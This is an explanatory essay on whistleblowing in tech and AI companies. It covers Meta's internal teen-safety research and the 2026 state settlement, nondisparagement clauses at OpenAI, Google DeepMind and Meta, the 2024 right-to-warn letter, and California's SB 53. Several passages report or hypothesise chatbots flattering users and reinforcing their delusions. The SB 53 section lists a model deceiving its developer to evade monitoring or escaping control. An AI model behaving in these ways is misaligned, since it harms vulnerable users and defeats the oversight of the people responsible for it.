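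Haugen's documents proved that Facebook's researchers had repeatedly told colleagues that a sizeable minority of struggling teenagers blamed Instagram for making things worse. They also proved that the company had not shared this when senators asked. They did not prove that Instagram had harmed those teenagers.

### What changed at the company

Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13 in late September 2021, during the backlash. That December it introduced an optional reminder to take a break, similar to the one OpenAI's researchers later proposed for ChatGPT.

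Two other changes that look like results of the leak came before it. The Wire reports that an internal study of June 2019 had suggested letting people hide like counts on posts. Facebook tested the idea that year and made it available in 2021, months before the *Journal*'s first article. It had also stopped ranking posts higher for angry-face reactions a year before the article appeared. Internal research could evidently change the product without a whistleblower, though slowly, and in the case of likes only as an option users had to find.

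### Later witnesses

Arturo Béjar had much closer knowledge of harm to teenagers than Haugen did. He had led engineering teams responsible for user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, where he worked on a survey of bad experiences. In November 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that about one in eight users under 16 in the survey said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days.

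Meta usually published a different measure, the share of views that went to content that broke its rules. That figure leaves out a sexual message to a 14-year-old if the message breaks no rule that software can detect. Béjar had emailed the survey's findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. He was a strong witness to what the company's leaders knew because he could name the survey, the recipients and the date. Meta answered that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things, and that it used both. That is true, but it does not explain why Meta regularly reported only the counts to the public.

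Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched user safety in Meta's virtual reality products, testified to senators in September 2025. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the recording and written notes deleted. Savage said that children under 13 were common in Meta's virtual worlds and that the company discouraged research that would have confirmed this.

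Meta called the allegations a selection of examples stitched together to fit a false story. It said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could well explain why the recording was deleted, but it is harder to see why the law would prevent a researcher from noting, without personal details, that a family had reported the problem.

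### The states' lawsuit and the 2026 settlement

State attorneys general were worried about Instagram before Haugen's documents became public. In May 2021, 44 of them urged Facebook to abandon its version of the app for children. In November, two months after the *Journal*'s articles, a group of states announced an investigation and cited the reports about Instagram's internal research. The leak probably gave them a reason to act sooner and an idea of which records to request.

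The states sued Meta in October 2023 after a multi-year investigation, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). They alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to foster compulsive use, misled families about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. The judge let much of the case proceed. In her ruling, published by FindLaw, she wrote that an alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" about addiction and mental harm fitted readily within the states' laws against deceptive practices. Such a claim depends on a difference between what a company knew and what it said, and internal research is the natural place to look for evidence of that. By the time of the trial, the states had obtained thousands of Meta's documents through the court process and did not need Haugen's copies.

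The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Béjar testified in the first week about the internal surveys of bullying, self-harm and violence, as OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports. Meta settled on 26 August. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general who joined the agreement, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

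The sum in the headlines is a maximum. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta owes roughly $5 billion more only if competitors such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use and make comparable payments. Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include Texas's separate agreement. Meta's payments run over ten years, and Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that its other obligations also expire after ten years.

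For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If competitors adopt equivalent rules, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a feed that does not use their personal data to choose posts. Meta may keep infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as a person keeps swiping.

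An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the states. This comes close to Haugen's 2021 request to Congress for full access to data for research that Facebook did not direct. But the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group founded by former staff of technology companies. If so, parents will still not see the numbers. Béjar also wanted more, and told Bansal and Hendrix that harm to young people "must be independently measured".

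Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement does not confirm anything in Haugen's documents. But a jury found against the company in New Mexico, which had sued separately. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children, and that a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico and Florida did not join the multistate settlement, and lawsuits by families and school districts continue.

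Haugen made the existence of the research public, and the states had good reason to look for the rest. But the settlement was not her doing alone, and California's official summary does not mention her. The agreement came nearly five years after her testimony, and it also depended on investigators with legal powers, other witnesses who knew more about the subject, and a trial that exposed Meta to enormous penalties.

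### Did the leak discourage research?

On the evening of Haugen's testimony, Zuckerberg wrote that if people attack companies that study their own effects, those companies will learn that it is safer not to look. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument does not depend on his motives. The *Journal* could quote Facebook's slide about teenage girls only because the company had surveyed them.

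The best evidence that this happened at Meta comes from documents that Sattizahn, Savage and other current and former staff gave to Congress, which the *Washington Post* described in September 2025. About six weeks after the first stories based on Haugen's papers, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children, politics, race, gender and harassment. Staff were told they could reduce the risk of such work by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might keep the communications out of court, and by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Facebook had separately restricted access to some internal discussion groups in October 2021, which would have made it harder for another whistleblower to read other teams' work.

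Meta responded that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. This rebuts a claim that it stopped all such research, but is only weak evidence against the more plausible claim that researchers avoided the questions most likely to embarrass the company. The 180 studies could include many on parental controls and none on how often adults approach children. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the proposals that managers rejected or rewrote before and after September 2021. Employees who took part in the review would know about some of those proposals.

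Haugen's leak cannot explain every study Meta abandoned. According to court filings unsealed in 2025, Meta dropped a project in 2020, before she disclosed anything, after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said the method was flawed. Lawyers may also have had reasons unrelated to the leak to review research on children. Still, the leak probably made Meta's researchers more guarded, given the timing of the new rules and the advice about wording. Future insiders may find reports that are harder to use as evidence, and the company may learn less about its users.

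### Why a chatbot company may have less to copy

Readers don't need technical knowledge to see what is wrong with giving 30 points to a furious comment and 1 to a like. Facebook's feed also relied on models trained to predict what people would do, but staff chose the points and could set those for the angry face to zero and see what happened. A chatbot company also has weights, such as those on hearts at Meta, but these affect the chatbot only through training, so OpenAI could not remove HH's flattery by changing one number.

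Outsiders could also see some of the effects of Facebook's formula. Political parties and BuzzFeed saw their audiences change within months and complained. When a person talks privately with a chatbot, no third party is in a position to notice such effects.

The largest difference may be in the research. By 2021 Facebook had years of written studies with samples, percentages and headlines. In spring 2025 OpenAI had only begun such work, with the MIT study. AI companies have since measured more, and they could do better than Instagram's researchers in one respect, because they have the conversations and don't need to rely on what teenagers remember feeling. But the managers who decide which studies to run have now seen internal research help cost Meta at least $12 billion.

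Chatbots now face the same kind of lawsuit. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT poses as an agreeable friend while it reinforces delusions and gives dangerous advice. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and keeps improving them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports OpenAI's claim that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that on average they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it. Like the favourable answers in Raychoudhury's post, these figures may be accurate and still leave out the teenagers the lawsuits are about. An employee could say whether OpenAI has studied its heaviest teenage users separately, and what it found.

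## Nondisparagement agreements and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

An employee who knew whether OpenAI had studied its heaviest teenage users might not be free to say. AI companies routinely make staff sign contracts that limit what they can reveal, and some have also restricted what staff can criticise. In May 2024 a public row over OpenAI's restrictions on criticism led the company to drop them. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all the leading AI companies to go further.

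### Secrets and criticism

A *confidentiality agreement*, often called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, bars a person from disclosing a company's non-public information. A *nondisparagement agreement* bars a person from criticising the company, even using information that is already public. News reports often call both NDAs.

Suppose the analyst whose A/B test showed a higher return rate, and possibly more delusion-reinforcing chats, had signed broad versions of both. If no law overrode them, they would treat her statements like this:

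| What the analyst says | Confidentiality agreement | Nondisparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "More users came back with the update." | Forbids it | Probably allows it |
| "We flagged more delusion-reinforcing chats with the update." | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |
| "Judging by the news, this company releases chatbots carelessly." | Allows it | Forbids it |

Companies want confidentiality because rivals could copy their methods and users expect their chats to stay private. A ban on criticism, by contrast, mainly protects a company's reputation. The usual defence is that it is part of a bargain in which a departing employee accepts money and both sides agree to stop arguing in public. That defence is reasonable if the employee can afford to refuse, but much weaker if refusing would cost her pay she has already earned.

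### How pay enforces silence

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar rights to part of the company's value. Employees earn it gradually, often over four years, and the equity they have earned is called *vested*. Suppose the analyst's company promises her 4,000 units over four years, each worth $300, and she resigns after three. She has 3,000 vested units, worth $900,000, and loses the 1,000 unvested units, worth $300,000.

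Even without a special contract, the unvested units give her a reason to keep quiet while she works there, because she would lose them if the company fired her. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, so a company can threaten to cancel it only if some document allows that. With such a document, the analyst would risk $900,000 whenever she criticised her former employer, for as long as she held the units.

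A company can also apply pressure less visibly, through share sales. If the company is private, the analyst can't sell her units on a stock exchange and has to wait for a *tender offer*, in which investors buy equity from staff on terms the company arranges. If the company can exclude her from these sales, she could own valuable equity and still be unable to pay her mortgage. Google and Meta lack this power over most former staff, who can sell ordinary shares on any trading day.

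### OpenAI's exit agreements

In its documents, OpenAI threatened to take away vested equity and deny access to share sales. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that the company expected departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. They also had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

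Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned just before Piper's article appeared. VentureBeat later reported that their departures had added to concerns about safety at the company. Because the exit agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether an employee who left and said nothing was content, indifferent or afraid of losing a lot of money.

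Sam Altman replied on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from sales. Altman had signed the papers, but he may have done so without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove that he knew about the provision.

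As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI never carried out the threat. But a threat like this succeeds when people sign and keep quiet, and then the company has no reason to carry it out.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticising the company. The ban still applied to those whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. CNBC reported in June that former staff still worried about being shut out of share sales. OpenAI then said that current and former employees could take part on the same terms.

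None of this changed the duty of confidentiality. In July the *Washington Post* reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the contracts had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the US government pays for some successful tips. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

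The SEC could test the allegation by reading the contracts. OpenAI's answer was incomplete because an employee whose company policy seems to allow disclosure, but whose contract seems to forbid it, may not know which one prevails, and the safest course is then to say nothing. The complaint would also have done little for someone worried about chatbot flattery, since the SEC would have a clear interest in the analyst's results only if the company had misled investors about them.

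### What the letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and others also published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It argues that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone except the company. The letter adds that ordinary whistleblower laws do not solve this because they focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

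Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Readers could not check the six anonymous signatures, but the current OpenAI employees' choice to withhold their names fits the signatories' claim that people feared retaliation.

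The letter lists risks ranging from deeper inequality to "manipulation and misinformation" to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. It doesn't define manipulation, which, next to misinformation, may refer to propaganda as much as to a chatbot that exploits a lonely person's wish for approval. Nor does it mention sycophancy or emotional dependence. Its argument about unregulated risks still applies to the analyst, because no law clearly forbids a company to release an update that brings people back more often and may reinforce a few more delusions.

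They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise these concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
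4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

### The analyst under the four principles

If her company accepted the ban on nondisparagement agreements, the analyst could resign, keep her $900,000 and tell a newspaper that the company tests its updates carelessly. She could not give the newspaper her results, because the first principle concerns criticism and leaves her confidentiality agreement in place. The principle also doesn't cover unvested pay. A colleague who stayed and spoke out would have to rely on the company's broader promises not to retaliate.

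The anonymous channel would help her more, since she could send the board or a regulator the actual figures. She now needs a larger test before release, and a board can order one. But if only three people ran the classifier on that experiment, removing her name from the report would hardly hide her identity. The recipient must also understand why a result that falls short of statistical significance can still justify further testing. An independent organisation with its own statisticians might handle that better than a company hotline.

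Allowing open criticism while protecting trade secrets leaves the analyst unsure what she can reveal. The company could plausibly call the size of the rise in return rates a trade secret, because a competitor would like to know what produced it. It is harder to see how a competitor would benefit from learning that a test was too small to rule out an increase in delusional conversations, so she might be able to say that much in public without giving figures. But she would be relying on her own view of what counts as a secret, and a company's lawyers usually take a broader one.

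The commitment covering publication after other processes have failed is the most far-reaching and the hardest to apply. The signatories do not define failure. If the board orders a larger test but releases the update while the test is running, the analyst may think the process has failed and the board may think it has worked. The signatories accept that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should start with an anonymous process once there is an adequate one that reaches the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Until then, they say, employees should remain free to go to the public.

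Going public early could also mislead people, because a headline would probably leave out that her result might be due to chance. Waiting for the larger test would give her a much stronger case, but by then the update might have reached hundreds of millions of users.

### Replies and objections

OpenAI replied to the letter that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. It pointed to its anonymous staff hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, which, according to VentureBeat, included many of its board members. Staff could take concerns to either, but both were part of the company, and the signatories' complaint was that they could speak only to the company.

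Joshua Achiam, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a deeper objection on X. He argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they might later denounce a launch.

Meta's experience gives some support to this worry about candour. After Frances Haugen's leak, the company advised researchers on sensitive topics to involve lawyers and describe findings more vaguely. Employees may never show an A/B test to an analyst they don't trust. But the worry applies mainly to publishing confidential documents. A former employee who says in general terms that a company was careless gives colleagues much less reason to hide their data. A good anonymous channel could also reduce leaks by giving people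 an alternative.

The letter addresses trade secrets but does not mention users' privacy, a serious omission when the evidence consists of conversations. The chats themselves would be the most persuasive proof that a chatbot reinforced delusions, but people may describe their illnesses, marriages and fears in them. Removing names might not disguise someone whose story is unusual. The analyst could avoid most of this problem by reporting only how many users her classifier flagged, but readers would then have to trust the classifier, or someone with proper access would have to check a sample.

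The signatories also did not explain which concerns count as "risk-related". The term clearly covers a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, but not a complaint about the price of a subscription. An employee's objection that lonely users may grow attached to a friendlier voice is harder to classify, particularly since the trial by OpenAI and MIT found some advantages for an engaging voice. If the company decides what counts, it can exclude whatever embarrasses it, but leaving the decision to the employee would make the limit nearly meaningless. An outside body could decide case by case, but the letter gives that body only the job of receiving concerns.

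### What the companies promised

Some companies adopted parts of the letter. Anthropic told its former staff in July 2024 that nondisparagement agreements they had signed would not stop them from raising safety concerns. That October it put a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages catastrophic risks, and added that employees could disclose the existence of any such clause. The same month, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy.

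In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. That summer the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders, campaigned for the others to publish theirs. An unpublished policy may be good, but outsiders can't check whether it covers harm to users or only disasters.

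Anthropic's published policy gave employees a channel for reporting violations of the policy itself. Because the policy dealt with catastrophic risks, a flattering chatbot would not normally qualify. The company's promise about public criticism covered "safety concerns", a broader term that it left undefined. OpenAI's published policy invited reports of suspected breaches of law or of company rules. Since May 2025, when OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, an employee could argue that releasing a model with bad sycophancy results broke such a rule. The analyst would have more difficulty, because her company had broken no rule by running a test that was too small. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to use contracts to silence certain employees, but like Anthropic's policy, it mostly covers catastrophic risks.

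### The lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Two years after the letter, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain discovered that they had promised never to criticise their employer. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected particularly to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

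Liguori spoke to reporters despite the clause. She told Breese (*‘Nice face of the devil’*, 2026) that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the risk of a lawsuit was different. Her resignation prompted colleagues to read their own contracts. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, dozens of them joined an internal discussion of the clause. The *Post* had examined one contract and interviewed two employees. Nobody has disclosed how many people signed the same terms.

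Google responded in early November. An executive told staff in Britain that the company does not enforce the restriction against former employees, and a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer apply it after employment ends. The spokesperson also told the *Post* that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*). But existing contracts did not change, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) noted, and the protesting staff wanted Google to remove the clause from those too.

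One of them said that "if it's not enforceable", then "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted from the *Post* in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Carelessness is another possible reason, since large companies reuse old contracts for years. Either way, Google could easily delete words that it says it will not use. An executive's announcement helps former staff, who could point to it in court, but a later executive might interpret it more narrowly.

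In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already limits nondisparagement clauses by voiding any part of an agreement that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. This protection continues after the job ends, according to Radar Digital. The disclosure must concern one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to someone's health or safety, and the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest. An analyst in London with evidence that a chatbot was worsening users' delusions might well meet that test, though the Act would not protect a general opinion that the company is greedy. She could take her evidence to her employer fairly safely, but to go to a newspaper she would have to meet stricter conditions, such as having raised the matter internally first or having good reason to fear retaliation.

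Liguori's case also shows that a promise to permit only "safety concerns" could exclude some protests. She was protesting existing military contracts, and a company that had made such a promise could have argued that her concerns were political.

### Meta's action against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Google's staff could also see how Meta enforced a nondisparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. When she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025, Meta immediately began arbitration, a private alternative to court, to stop her from promoting it.

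One of the allegations in Wynn-Williams's lawsuit against Meta concerns user manipulation. *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) says that Facebook detected when girls aged 13 to 17 deleted selfies and immediately showed them advertisements for beauty products. By her own account, she first learned of the practice after a presentation for advertisers leaked publicly, so she did not witness how it began, but she can testify to what followed. She says that she asked for an independent audit, and that executives refused and told her that lawyers had discouraged using the word "audit". Facebook said publicly that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state.

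Wynn-Williams signed the clause in a severance agreement two weeks after Facebook fired her. It bars "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" to anyone about the company's products, management, staff or finances. A comment can break the clause even if it is true. Truth would be a defence if Meta sued her for defamation, but according to her complaint, it has not done so. Her publisher made a similar point, saying in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that the arbitrator's order did not refer to the book's claims.

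She argues that she signed under duress. Losing her job had already cost her 13,167 unvested stock units. Her lawyers value these at about $8 million, although they use the 2026 share price, which was far higher than in 2017. She also says she needed the agreement to keep health insurance for herself and two small children, and to be reimbursed for more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' hotels and other business expenses.

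Meta says that she broke an agreement she had accepted. At a court hearing in August 2026, the company said she had taken a $780,000 payment and agreed to arbitrate disputes, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. In a statement quoted in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta called the book "divorced from reality, disparaging and riddled with false claims" and accused her of using the courts to sell copies. It also said that an arbitrator had already ruled that the book broke the agreement.

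That ruling was interim. The emergency arbitrator could not block publication, because the publishers had not signed the agreement, but he barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or criticising Meta. She says in her complaint that he did so without hearing from her, and that a second arbitrator, who will decide the whole dispute, has declined to lift the order. Someone with a serious illness, two children and a large unpaid expense claim may have been in no position to refuse $780,000, even though a payment that large makes the agreement look like a real bargain.

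In the agreement, Meta also promised not to issue critical statements about her. Yet it has publicly attributed her firing to poor performance and "toxic behaviour" (The Next Web, 2026). Meta could argue that her book released it from that promise.

Wynn-Williams's case is also relevant to Google's assurance to its staff. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would stop forcing people to take sexual harassment claims to arbitration. In her book she accuses an executive of harassing her, and she says she relied on the announcement when she decided to speak. Meta can reply that the promise covered employees' harassment claims, while its own claim concerns a book that criticises the whole company. An employee who relies on a company's announcement instead of a changed contract risks a similar dispute over what the announcement covers.

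Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the agreement, so 16 critical remarks would cost Wynn-Williams more than the whole payment she received. Meta has also asked for $1,500 for each breach of the interim order, its lawyers' fees and her income from events, according to PPC Land. She alleges in her lawsuit that people working for Meta have attended and photographed her public appearances. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which she wrote, "You worry which word will produce the next legal letter." She sat in silence on a panel at the Hay literary festival in 2026.

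Her allegations reached the public despite the order. The book became a bestseller, and she testified to a Senate committee in April 2025, a month after the order. But she cannot answer a journalist who asks how she knew about the advertisements, or who else was in the room when executives refused the audit. The allegation is serious and has been flatly denied, and readers have no easy way to question her about it.

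### The British proposal

Wynn-Williams now lives in Britain, where she gave the annual Orwell lecture on 26 November 2026. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* describes how she had to avoid speaking directly about her own experience. She compared a dispute with a large company to "one person against a building full of lawyers". That week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he was bringing forward limits on NDAs that would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, even if they had signed one.

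Meta whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams welcomed Burnham's plan for a UK ban on non-disclosure agreements. But she asked him to apply it to existing agreements and to free technology workers to raise concerns about AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* report.

The change Burnham described would not help the analyst, who is not a victim of crime or harassment and has never met the users who may have been harmed. It would not cover Wynn-Williams's allegation about teenage girls either, although it might cover the harassment she says she suffered, if Parliament made the change retrospective and it extended to an agreement with an American company. It is reasonable to start with victims, because they are speaking about their own lives and seldom reveal trade secrets. But an employee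 who has seen harm to other people does not have the same claim to tell the story, and needs a separate rule.

### What former staff can still say

People who have no nondisparagement agreement, or whose company has released them from one, can explain why they left, criticise decisions the company has announced, and comment on figures it has published, all without revealing secrets. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A researcher who left Google's laboratory in 2026 published an essay called *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Steven Adler criticised OpenAI's mental health statistics using only what the company had released.

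Employees can also criticise the industry without mentioning their employer. The right-to-warn letter accuses no company by name, which may have made signing easier for people with different contracts.

Leike had led a team at OpenAI, so his opinion about its priorities deserved more weight than a stranger's. But his remark could mean that OpenAI ignored clear evidence of harm, or that it gave his team less computing power than he wanted. OpenAI could answer that it takes safety seriously, and readers would have no facts to check either statement against.

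If the analyst resigned and kept to her confidentiality agreement, she might say that her company cares more about return rates than about vulnerable users. The company would reply that it tests every update carefully, and both could believe what they said. The argument would change if she could add that staff had run a classifier for delusions on a particular test, that it flagged more users with the update, and that a manager had declined to order a larger test. These are claims about specific events, so the company could refute a false one by producing the record.

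A former employee can help to some extent by suggesting questions for journalists to ask, such as whether the company checks its A/B tests for signs of delusion, how many users it would need to detect a rise, and who sees the result. These questions reveal nothing if the company has already announced that it uses classifiers to detect such signs. Otherwise, they may disclose that the classifiers exist, and her former employer's lawyers may notice.

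## What California and US federal law protect

A confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop an employee from making a report that a statute protects. The analyst would therefore want to know whether a statute protects her report. California's laws are the place to start because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the companies that build the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code, which protect some employees who report catastrophic risks. An older provision, section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of the law.

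### Which employees and which dangers

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Large* frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. The list has probably grown since.

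The strongest protections belong to a *covered employee*, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes injury or property loss.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
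- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be a foreseeable one that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

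1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Section 1107.2, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*, does not count a fall in share value as property damage. A manipulation scandal that cut a company's market value by billions would therefore not meet the property damage threshold through that loss.

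### The analyst's evidence under SB 53

The analyst ran a classifier for delusion-reinforcing chats on an A/B test, and it is not clear that this counts as work on critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that a broad reading of "covered employee" could include much of a company's staff, because anyone who works on information security helps prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The analyst is probably covered if she also checks whether models deceive their monitors, but a colleague who only measures return rates probably isn't.

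Suppose she is covered. If her result is real and holds for a service the size of ChatGPT, the update would affect about 400,000 more people. If one in 5,000 of them were seriously harmed, for example by stopping their medication, that would be 80 people, above the threshold of 50. But they would be harmed in separate conversations over many months. LawAI warns that the words "single incident" could exclude this kind of danger even if it threatened hundreds of lives.

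She could argue that releasing the update was the single incident. But the model would still have to do something on the list, which doesn't include agreeing with a user that strangers are sending them coded messages. The nearest item is theft, including theft by false pretences. A chatbot that tricked people into sending it money on its own might qualify if the losses were large enough. But the chatbot that praised Dana's plan for a second bakery took nothing from her, since she spent her savings on her own shop.

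Her weak statistics are a smaller problem because she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, so she could report a serious risk before proving it. But an increase in delusional chats would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if a test conclusively showed the increase.

### Where a covered employee can take a report

Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, allows a covered employee to report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list the press, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even when danger is imminent.

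*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that it is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority". An employee who followed Frances Haugen's example could report a catastrophic risk to the SEC. She would be less sure of her protection if she told a senator, and SB 53 would not protect her if she told the *Wall Street Journal*.

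SB 53 limits contracts in the same way. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting these dangers, or breaches of SB 53, to the listed recipients. It also may not sign a contract that stops them from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. Both rules could still allow a clause that forbids interviews with journalists. If the analyst were covered and had signed such a clause, she could ignore it to call the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 would not protect her if she told a reporter the same facts.

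Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report. This partly meets the right-to-warn letter's request for an anonymous route to the board, and makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning.

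But LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reported a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and fired her.

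### If the company retaliates

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to ChatGPT's planned adult mode and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her colleagues will have noticed this.

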